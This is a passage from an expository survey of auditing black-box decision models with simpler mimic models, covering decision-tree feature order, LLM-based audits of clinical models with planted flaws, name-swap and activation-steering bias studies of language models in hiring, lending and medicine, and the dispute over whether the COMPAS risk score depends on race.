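At each level, the standard algorithm for building a tree chooses the feature that best separates approvals from refusals. It uses the *Gini index* to measure how mixed a set of cases is. If a share $q$ of the cases are approvals, the index is $2q(1-q)$, the probability that two cases drawn at random, with replacement, have different decisions. Splitting by salary puts all three approvals among the five high earners, whose index is 0.48. The five low earners have an index of 0, so the average, weighted by group size, is 0.24. Splitting by species leaves the six elves evenly divided, with an index of 0.5, and the four ogres with an index of 0, for a weighted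 average of 0.30. Salary gives the lower average, so the tree splits by salary first and by species on the second and last level.

The same reasoning works for longer rules. Suppose a bank approves only people who meet every one of several independent conditions, one of which is belonging to the favoured group. Let $p_k$ be the share of people who meet condition $k$, and $P$ the share who meet them all. Everyone who fails condition $k$ gets a refusal, so that side of the split is not mixed at all. Among those who meet it, the share of approvals is $P/p_k$. The average index after the split is therefore

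$$p_k \times 2\,\frac{P}{p_k}\left(1-\frac{P}{p_k}\right) = 2P\left(1-\frac{P}{p_k}\right)$$

This is lowest for the condition that the fewest people meet, so the tree starts with the rarest favourable value and works towards the most common. If more people belong to the favoured group than meet any other condition, the tree splits on group membership last, however many conditions there are.

For example, suppose group B makes up 20% of applicants and the bank never lends to them. The bank also imposes four other conditions, each of which 70% of applicants meet. Group membership then appears only on the tree's fifth level, after the other conditions have eliminated 76% of applicants. An auditor who limited the tree to four levels to keep it readable would not see group membership at all. Her tree would agree with the bank on about 95% of applicants, compared with 81% for a tree that refused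 everyone. It would also approve the same share of each group, although the bank approves no one in group B.

Group membership is as important in this rule as the other conditions, because an applicant has to meet all of them. A decision tree has to test one feature first, but trees that test the features in different orders can make exactly the same decisions. Wilhelm and Zweig point out that this undermines two common measures of a feature's importance: how high it appears in the tree and how many cases it helps to classify.

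Wilhelm and Zweig also consider a less extreme bank, which refuses everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high salary, and approves those with a medium salary only if they are elves. Elves and ogres are equally numerous and have the same spread of salaries. They prove that up to half of the population can have medium salaries without species becoming the first feature in the tree. If half have medium salaries and a quarter have low salaries, the bank approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres, but the tree still starts with salary and species comes second.

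These results are proofs about invented data in which the conditions are independent, which is rare in real credit files. When features are correlated, their order can differ from branch to branch. A reader who followed a complete tree to the bottom would also find the rule about species. But if the bank used a proxy such as district instead, species might not appear at any level.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that high-fidelity mimic models can look much fairer than the models they copy. Wilhelm and Zweig note that in the example where the bank refuses every ogre, comparing approval rates in the bank's own decisions would expose the discrimination immediately.

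### Planted flaws in clinical models

The most recent experiments test whether an auditor can find a specific fault in a model as well as copy its outputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, using simulated patients. In one network's training data, they lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as if some had gone home to die and nobody had noted it. The network's predictions for this group were 1.6 lower in log-odds than those of a network trained on unbiased records, enough to lower a 50% risk to 17%.

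GPT-6 Astra, given only a calculation tool that returned the network's predictions, found the group in all three runs and placed the age boundary correctly. It reported no such group in three runs on the unbiased network. Access to the network's weights did not improve the results. Liu and Yang also tried two scripts that searched for patterns an additive mimic couldn't explain. One, an exhaustive search, found the group but set the age boundary at 70. The other, a small decision tree, missed the group and picked out an unusual laboratory value instead.

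Astra found the group by comparing the network with an additive model, so the method works only when the bias affects a particular combination of features. If the records had understated deaths equally for all women, the network would have learned a lower weight for women, the additive model would have reproduced it, and the comparison would have shown nothing unusual.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, then ran a blinded test on the stroke models described earlier, which had been trained on data from real patients. The test included two original models of each of four types, and three flawed copies of each original. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before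 treatment. The subgroup errors and jumps changed the log-odds by 1, enough to move a 50% risk to 27% or 73%.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries. Its instructions described these three kinds of problem but did not say that anyone had planted them. The researchers set the rules for judging its answers before the first run. Astra's mimic models had a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard regression that represented what a human analyst might fit. The mimics were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms to the regression's 42.

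Astra found 23 of the 24 planted flaws in all three runs and missed the other one every time. The missed flaw was in a logistic regression that predicted death. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, so that it lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The factor's original effect was 0.29 in log-odds, smaller than those of the other reversed factors, which ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

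Fidelity did not track detection:

| Type of audited model | Mean R-squared, Astra | Mean R-squared, analyst | Flaws Astra found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model) | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 |

The only miss was in a logistic regression, the type of model Astra copied best. Its mimics had a mean R-squared of at least 0.962 for every logistic regression, while the mean for a neural network never exceeded 0.958. The miss shows that a close copy doesn't guarantee finding a model's flaws, though a single case can't establish that better copies make flaws harder to find.

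One likely reason is that copying a model and judging it are different tasks. A mimic can reproduce a negative weight on visuospatial disorder, but the auditor also has to recognise that the weight contradicts medical knowledge. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison had a list of established risk factors and found all 24 flaws, including this one. The script had an advantage, because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for. An auditor who finds the lender's 6-point deduction for district D likewise has to judge whether it is justified.

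Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. But in 68 of the 69 successful runs on models with a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first.

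Many of the unexpected patterns that Astra reported were real in the models but not in patients. Of 601 such patterns in the eight original models, 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. After Liu and Yang discarded the patterns that failed a check on the training data, a third of the rest held, about the same share as for patterns found by a simple statistical search.

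The test covered large flaws of three announced kinds, and Astra had access to every input. Two of the planted flaws made the models underestimate the risk for women with particular symptoms, and Astra found both in all three runs. But sex was one of the models' inputs, so Astra could query the same patient as a man and as a woman. Liu and Yang did not test a model that underestimated women's risk through other features without having sex as an input.

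## Experiments on language models

Liu and Yang used a language model as the auditor, and every model it examined took a fixed list of inputs. A language model that makes the decisions itself has no such list. Suppose the lender replaces its formula, which used inputs such as income and district, with a language model that scores each applicant's letter. The model may respond to the applicant's job, tone, spelling or choice of words, and it may score the same letter differently on another run. If the auditor's reconstruction fits poorly, the cause may therefore be wording the auditor overlooked or random variation in the scores.

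### Turning text into features

To train a mimic model, the auditor first has to code each letter as a row of features, such as stated income, years in the current job and number of spelling mistakes. Anything she doesn't code acts as a hidden input, even though it appears in the letter. Suppose the coded features account for a variance of 25 in the scores, and uncoded wording adds 9, unrelated to those features. Her best possible R-squared is then 25/34, or about 0.74.

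In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), random forests trained on measurable features of essays reproduced the scores of DeBERTa, a language model trained to mark them, with an R-squared of 0.81 to 0.95 on unseen essays. Linear combinations of a few features did worse, so an auditor who tried only those would have wrongly concluded that the features explained less of the scoring than they do. Because a marking model of this kind normally gives the same essay the same score every time, the unexplained 5% to 19% of the variance probably comes from wording that the features don't capture or from limitations of the forests.

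An auditor could avoid coding the letters by using a second language model as the mimic, since it can read them directly. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares open language models with closed ones, reports that two models can make matching predictions while giving weight to different parts of the input.

She could also write the letters herself from a template, changing only the features she has chosen. She would then know every feature exactly and could vary each one independently. But real letters differ in ways the template doesn't. In the example above, a mimic could fit perfectly on letters from a template that never varied the uncoded wording, though the same mimic would reach only 0.74 on real letters.

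### The noise ceiling

Language models usually generate text by choosing each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same letter can get different scores. No mimic model can predict this variation, which is the randomness term in the earlier breakdown of unexplained variance.

Let $\mu$ be the average score a letter would get over many runs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its scores between runs, averaged over all letters. If the auditor averages $k$ runs for each letter, the highest R-squared that any mimic can reach is

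$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \sigma^2/k}$$

This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. To estimate $\sigma^2$, she can score every letter twice. The gap between the two runs contains the noise from both, so its average square is $2\sigma^2$. If the average squared gap is 8, then $\sigma^2$ is 4. With a $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ of 25, the ceiling is 25/29, or 0.86, for single scores and 25/26, or 0.96, for averages of four scores. She can also estimate the ceiling for single scores directly, because it equals the correlation between the two runs across all letters.

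If her mimic reaches an R-squared of 0.75 on single scores, about 0.14 of the unexplained 0.25 is noise. The other 0.11 comes from uncoded wording or weaknesses in the mimic, and she can try to reduce it.

Developers can make a model more consistent by setting its *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, although this doesn't guarantee identical answers. A model with a high noise ceiling can still be sensitive to wording. It might give a letter the same score a hundred times and then score a paraphrase of it differently.

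### Fitting simple models to hiring and medical decisions

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, applied this approach to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is used at the freelance marketplace where they work. They wrote 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and type of name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had the model rate the chance of hiring from 0 to 10, three times per pair.

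The ratings changed between runs for 2.48% of the 172,800 pairs, and never by more than 1 point. The standard deviation of all the ratings was 1.3. Even if every pair that changed had varied as much as possible, noise would make up less than 0.2% of the variance in the averaged ratings, which puts the ceiling at about 0.998.

A linear regression reached an R-squared of 0.90, and almost none of the unexplained tenth of the variance is noise. A random forest reached 0.93 on its training data, which suggests that some attributes matter in combination. The regression may also have left out relevant details of the projects.

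Having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, and having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2. A female name added 0.002 points and an Arabic name 0.001, neither distinguishable from zero. Because every attribute varied independently, these weights can't reflect the effect of another attribute in the profile.

The averages hide some differences. Among candidates who matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the rating by 0.026 points. But a lack of experience lowered the ratings of candidates with Arabic names by 0.071 points less than it lowered those of men with European names. Such effects partly cancel out, as the lender's bonus and penalty for group B did in an earlier example. They are also far too small to affect the overall fit, since the regression's predictions were typically off by about 0.4 points. To find them, an auditor has to test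 the group weights directly.

The result also depended on the task. For a second occupation, writing web content for search engines, female names lowered the rating on average. Names also had a larger effect when the model ranked three developers side by side, though Hoffmann and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

Race had a much larger weight in a medical task. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, questioned three older models about simulated patients. One task was to use a patient's age, sex, race and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for black patients. Its 2021 replacement has no race term because medical opinion had rejected the adjustment.

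Han and colleagues collected each model's answers for 20,000 patients and fitted an equation of the same form to them. The fits had R-squared values from 0.840 to 0.957.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

Han and colleagues assigned race at random, so the weight GPT-4 and Claude gave it can't come from a correlated input, and the models must have been using race directly. Overestimating kidney function can hide kidney disease and delay treatment.

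The linear mimics fit less well for heart disease risk, with R-squared values from 0.683 to 0.876. In this task, each patient had 20 risk factors and each model answered ten times. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, but a linear model is also wrong for this task because it can predict a negative risk. For example, the GPT-4 mimic's weights give a healthy 40-year-old woman with ordinary blood pressure, weight and blood tests a ten-year risk of about −11%.

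Han and colleagues fitted GPT-4's estimates of lung capacity separately for men and women. The estimates were 0.013 litres lower for black men than for white men, and 0.162 litres lower for black women than for white women. A mimic with a single weight for race would have put the difference at roughly the average, 0.09 litres, which is too large for men and too small for women.

### Changing only the applicant's identity

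An auditor can test whether a name affects a language model's decision without using a mimic model. She can submit the same application twice with different names, as researchers have long done with human employers.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the candidate's qualifications and past jobs but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases, so that a woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

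To find out which cues mattered, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and swapped the phrases between the male and female versions. A male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimates by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models when the phrases were held fixed. Only one model showed a clear effect in the senior role. The male-coded phrases raised the estimates by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and role when the name, title and pronouns were held fixed.

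The phrases therefore affect salary even when the name doesn't change. This could be proxy use if the model uses them as signs of gender. But "technical lead" and "people manager" also describe different kinds of work, so the model may be responding to that difference instead, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The lender's deduction for district D has the same ambiguity.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one typically white name and one typically black name in each pair. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs.

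Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, again changing only names. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about two of the 36 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

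The format of the audit affected the rankings about as much as group membership did. Candidates listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of group membership was 0.049, but the data can't establish that the effect of order is larger. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so these ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by mixing applications of different quality and balancing how they were assigned to groups.

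One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks shows how easily an audit can mislead. When they reworded the instructions, black applicants appeared to do 0.32 points worse. But the groups had received different applications in that part of the test, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

### Why the results differ

| Task | What differed between versions | Audited models | Result |
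|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating salaries | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, phrases | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Male versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Approving mortgages | Name | Gemma 3, with checks on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Approval rates almost equal |
| Judging job, loan and emergency cases | Name | Five newer models | No group difference survived correction |

The salary and mortgage results conflict less than they seem to, because the consistent gap in salaries is between men and women, while the mortgage experiment tested only race. Racial gaps in the salary experiment varied widely between models. In the ordinary recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, and none were for Llama.

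The salary experiment also used stronger cues and a finer measure. In several cases the phrases had a clear effect but the name did not, so an audit that changes only names would miss the effect. Salary estimates can also show small changes, such as 2%, whereas approvals change only for applicants close to the cut-off. If salary estimates had a standard deviation of 30% of their average, a 2% gap would be about 0.07 standard deviations. That is too small for Vohra and Ravikiran's audit to detect in its least sensitive comparison, where the minimum was 0.22.

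A null result can also mean the model didn't detect the cue. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from a complete résumé, the answers matched the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions. The figure was 48% for Native American versions and 8% for white ones, mostly because the models answered that the group couldn't be determined.

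Part of the difference may be due to the models, since Vohra and Ravikiran's are much newer than GPT-3.5, which has been retired. Too many things vary at once to say how much each contributes.

### Information about race inside a model

Tripathy and Buckmann also examined Gemma 3's *activations*, the long list of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They subtracted the activations for each white-name application from those for its black-name twin and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The average difference grew from layer to layer but almost vanished at the last one.

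They then took 32 approved applications with white names, multiplied the average difference by up to 40, and added it to the activations. At some middle layers, the strongest setting turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applications with black names had little effect. In Qwen2.5 the pattern reversed, with the largest effects on applications with black names, and in Llama 3.1 the method didn't produce reliable changes.

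Gemma therefore contains information about race that can change its decisions when amplified, but this doesn't show that Gemma normally uses that information. The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations at the layers where Tripathy and Buckmann compared the two, so multiplying it by 40 made a very large change to the activations. As a check, they repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so they changed the activations less.

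Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used a related method on simulated court, credit, college admission and medical decisions. They removed explicit signs of the protected attribute from the text, then adjusted the model's internal representation of that attribute. The decisions often depended substantially on the attribute, even where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs had found little bias. They also report that a different way of altering the text revealed bias these tests had missed, which is better evidence of a practical problem than the internal adjustment alone.

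In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly three small models internally represented a user as an expert. They report that this strength varied with demographic details that barely affected the complexity of the models' answers. Their evidence is weaker for race and gender, because they report no significant differences for either in the caption to their main results.

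### Recovering group membership without names

Removing names doesn't remove every sign of group membership. The lender's original formula doesn't use names, so it would pass any test that changes only names, yet its scores are 3.6 points lower on average for group B.

Text can contain many weak proxies for the applicant's group, such as phrases with the 60/40 split described earlier. A letter with one such phrase has a 60% chance of coming from group B. With five independent phrases, the odds are $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Deleting the applicant's name and pronouns does not remove these phrases.

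Dialect can indirectly signal a person's race. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the same work as finding that models respond more favorably when someone's group is stated explicitly than when it is conveyed indirectly. An audit that states each applicant's race could therefore underestimate the bias applicants face when only their writing reveals their race. Keita and colleagues have since found that swapping a few words on a résumé can change a salary estimate even when the name stays the same.

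A hospital can remove a patient's details from the file, but Ceccon and colleagues' results on chest images showed that the scan itself can still reveal the patient's group. Unlike text, an image has no words that can be deleted to hide this information.

### The model's written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the auditor more text to code. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They used eight prompts for which the model's answers varied from run to run, and changed only the candidate's name. For each prompt and each type of name, they collected 500 answers with their reasoning. They replaced names and pronouns in the reasoning with neutral words, then grouped sentences with similar meanings.

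Reasoning of this kind almost never mentions race or gender, but the model made some points more often for black women and others more often for white men. Some points favoured an interview, while others, such as that a candidate was overqualified, made a refusal more likely. The points made relatively more often for black women tended to be more favourable, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25.

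Macar and colleagues then estimated how much of the difference in interview decisions these sentences could account for. The calculation is a coefficient shift. Let $c$ be the weight on group when it is the only feature in a regression of the decisions, and $c'$ its weight after the auditor adds features for which kinds of sentence appeared. The share that the sentences account for is

$$\frac{c-c'}{c}$$

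Macar and colleagues found that adding the sentences removed an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview rates across the eight résumés, though the result was statistically significant for only five of them. At that average, if black women got interviews 10 percentage points more often, the gap would shrink to 2.25 points after adding the sentences.

The 77.5% figure comes from a regression, not from the experiments in which Macar and colleagues regenerated parts of the reasoning, so it doesn't show that the sentences caused that share of the difference. It also doesn't show that the share was justified. In the experiments, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a refusal but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. If the regression included sentences like that, they would raise the share without explaining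 why the model treated the candidates differently.

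## Studies of the COMPAS risk score

Researchers could query the hiring and medical models freely, but not COMPAS, the score used in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. Several groups tried to reconstruct COMPAS from largely the same records, and they disagree about whether it depends on race.

### The score and its inputs

Northpointe, which also trades as equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe (2012) describes COMPAS as a statistical assessment of offenders' risks and needs, meant to support decisions about placing them in the community.

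The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. The company keeps its calculations secret, but its guide for practitioners gives their general form, which Rudin and colleagues set out. Groups of items feed into subscales, such as history of violence. The score for violent reoffending then adds up five terms:

$$\text{raw score} = -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{violence}) + w_4(\text{vocation and education}) + w_5(\text{noncompliance})$$

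The general score uses the same two ages, plus subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. Neither formula includes race. The company converts each raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. It doesn't publish the weights or how answers combine into subscales.

In 2018, an article in Science Advances described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the risk assessment has only six, and that most of the other items concern offenders' needs. Presumably each of the six combines several answers into a total, as the subscales do. By Rudin and colleagues' count, each of the two scores draws on up to 26 items besides the ages.

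ProPublica's records cover 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessments made before trial, when the county mainly used the score. The records include each person's age, sex, race, charges and time in jail, but not their answers to the questionnaire.

### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a score predicting a future crime. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that this figure comes from a logistic regression that predicted whether a person's score was medium or high rather than low, adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending.

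The 45% describes one kind of defendant. In the coefficients that Rudin and colleagues reprint, the constant is −1.526 in log-odds, and being black adds 0.477. The constant corresponds to a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score, and that of a black man with the same details, are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.526}} = 17.9\%, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.049}} = 25.9\%$$

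The black defendant is 45% more likely than the white defendant to get a medium or high score. Being under 25 adds 1.308 to the log-odds for both, which raises the chance to 44.6% for the white defendant and 56.4% for the black defendant. The black defendant is then only 27% more likely to get such a score, although the race coefficient is the same.

Northpointe objected that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to the score with other factors held constant, not trying to predict who would reoffend. The regression is therefore a small mimic model and can fail in the same ways as other mimic models.

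One weakness of ProPublica's regression is that it groups age into three bands, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45, and treats everyone within a band as the same age. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, both in the middle band. If the score falls with age inside that band, race will absorb some of the effect of age, just as group absorbed some of the effect of debt when the auditor fitted a straight line to the lender's debt bands. An early draft by Rudin and colleagues objected that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but their published article corrects this.

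Rudin and colleagues also point out that ProPublica controlled for later reoffending, which nobody could have known about when the county calculated the scores. This matters less, because ProPublica reports the racial gap both with and without that control.

The gap is easy to reproduce. Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the features from the raw records, dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, and got a race coefficient of 0.521 from 5,759 people. They agree that a model that includes race predicts COMPAS scores well, but deny that this proves COMPAS depends on race.

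### Mimic models that stop at 2 points

Tan and colleagues trained four types of mimic model on ProPublica's data to predict the 1-to-10 score. Their errors were almost identical:

| Mimic model | RMSE, in points |
|---|---|
| Linear | 2.11 |
| Additive | 2.01 |
| Additive, with pairs of features | 2.00 |
| Random forest | 2.02 |

If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, their standard deviation would be 2.87, and an RMSE of 2 would mean that the mimics left about half of the variation unexplained (an R-squared of about 0.52).

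A poor choice of model is an unlikely cause, since the random forest did no better than the additive models. More data of the same kind barely helped. That leaves missing inputs or errors in the records. In Tan and colleagues' test for missing features, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the errors of the COMPAS mimic and those of the outcome model was 0.10 to 0.13. The intervals for the other three scores were all between 0.00 and 0.03.

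A correlation this small can still reflect an important missing input, as it did for the lender's district, but the test can also give false alarms. The company's guide is stronger evidence here because it lists inputs that ProPublica never had.

Tan and colleagues then compared the mimic's curves with those of the outcome model, which predicted actual reoffending from the same features:

- **Prior offences:** the two models agreed.
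- **Race:** the mimic gave black defendants more risk than the outcomes warranted, and white defendants less.
- **Sex:** the mimic gave women more risk than the outcomes warranted, and men less.
- **Age:** the models agreed between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19 the mimic predicted low risk, while the outcome model put risk at about its highest.

Some of these comparisons rest on few people, since only 3% of the sample were aged 18 to 20 and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against black people, in which case the true racial disparity could be larger than the one they found. But race in the mimic may also be a proxy for missing questionnaire answers, such as whether the person has a job.

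### Subtracting the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues reject Tan and colleagues' curves for this reason. They think an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS, but that any of its curves could be distorted by correlation with the missing answers. The gaps in the data are large:

| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
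| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |

For the general score, then, they had 4 of the 26 items. The 12 missing items on vocation and education cover:

- whether the person finished high school, the last grade completed, and usual grades
- any suspension or expulsion, and any repeated grade
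- whether the person has a job, has a skill or trade, and can verify an employer or school
- how much of the past year the person spent working or studying
- whether the person wants more training, and how they rate their chances in a good job
- how hard it is for them to find work above the minimum wage

Rudin and colleagues call questions like the last one direct proxies for socioeconomic status.

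Instead of fitting every feature at once, they tried to isolate the effect of age. Their method relies on four assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- Only the two ages can lower a score. The other terms are never negative.
- At any given age, the lowest score belongs to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose subscale terms are all zero.
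- The data include at least one such person at most ages.

If these hold, the lowest raw score at each age contains nothing except the effect of age. Plotted against age, these lowest scores form the bottom edge of the data, and under the formula in the company's guide that edge should be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a bend. For the general score, they fitted

$$f(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} -0.056\,\text{age} - 0.181 & \text{up to } 33.27 \\ -0.033\,\text{age} - 0.961 & \text{from } 33.27 \text{ to } 49.82 \\ -0.021\,\text{age} - 1.534 & \text{from } 49.82 \end{cases}$$

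An extra year of age lowers a young adult's score by more than twice as much as a 60-year-old's. The difference is larger for the violent score, whose slope is −0.205 up to about age 22 and −0.026 after about 48.

The evidence for the bend is fairly good, even though each curve is based on only about 100 people. At many ages, several people had the same lowest score, as one would expect if they had all reached the floor. Rudin and colleagues also considered whether the bend appeared only because the data contain more young people, and so more extreme scores at young ages. When they sampled at most 150 people of each age, the curve hardly changed.

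The curve also shows how much ProPublica's age bands could matter. It gives −1.693 at age 27 and −2.029 at age 33, a difference of about 0.34 raw points between the median black and white defendants. The regression would see no difference in age between them. (The age gap among people *within* the middle band could be smaller than the gap between the overall medians.)

Most people on the bottom edge were first arrested at their current age, so the edge combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, and the method can't separate them. Subtracting the edge is accurate for people with no earlier arrests, but it may subtract too much for a 40-year-old first arrested at 18.

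The curve also conflicts with Tan and colleagues' result for the youngest defendants. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, age adds most to the score at 18, whereas Tan and colleagues' mimic gives 18- and 19-year-olds low risk. Missing answers that are related to age could explain the difference. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may instead lower its predictions for very young people because it doesn't model how age interacts with features such as sex and the type of charge.

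### How much race adds

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the general score, then predicted the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. The errors below are in raw points, so they can't be compared with the 2-point errors on the 1-to-10 scale. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A support vector machine is another flexible method.

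| Model | RMSE without race | RMSE with race | Smallest gap that fits, in raw points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.20 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.25 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.20 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Adding race to the boosted trees that mimic COMPAS improved accuracy only slightly, removing about 6% of the remaining squared error. Nearly all of the error without race therefore came from variation within racial groups.

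The average gap between groups is a different quantity, and a small gain in accuracy can hide a substantial one. As with the lender's 2-point penalty, a constant gap lowers the mean squared error by the square of the gap times the variance of group among people with the same features. With two groups, that variance is at most 0.25. For the boosted trees this gives

$$\text{gap} \ge \sqrt{\frac{0.521^2 - 0.506^2}{0.25}} \approx 0.25$$

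The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each model. According to the age curve, being roughly four years younger adds 0.20 to 0.25 points to the raw score of someone under 33.

That gap is not obviously smaller than the one ProPublica found. It is 0.4 to 0.5 times the size of the remaining error. In a logistic regression, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 1.81, so ProPublica's coefficient of 0.477 is about 0.26 times the size of the error. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, though this comparison is rough. The data include more than two racial groups, and Hispanic defendants scored lower than white ones in ProPublica's regression, so they may account for part of the gain from adding race. Some of the gain may also be overfitting.

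The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Rudin and colleagues' age curve avoids the problem of missing answers, if their assumptions hold, but their test for race does not. That test adds race to a model that still lacks 22 of the 26 items, the same fault they find in Tan and colleagues' work. The missing items could explain the entire gap, and the gap could also understate their effects. For example, if black defendants scored higher on vocation and education, and white defendants with similar records scored higher on substance abuse, the two differences would partly cancel.

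The test also can't detect proxies among the features it holds constant, such as prior arrests. Age alone can produce a racial gap in false positive rates. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, because the black defendants tended to be younger, though the gap for COMPAS was larger. Rudin and colleagues argue that age is a legitimate predictor with no causal link to race. That is a reasonable defence of using age, but it doesn't automatically justify using prior arrests.

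Rudin and colleagues' other argument is that mimics without race fit nearly as well as those with it. But the same reasoning would also support the opposite conclusion, since a mimic that uses race fits at least as well as one that doesn't. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's range for the violence score covers both kinds of mimic, but none that uses all 26 items. A mimic with every answer might fit far better than any of those, and its reliance on race could then fall outside the range.

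### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer the main points of that reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

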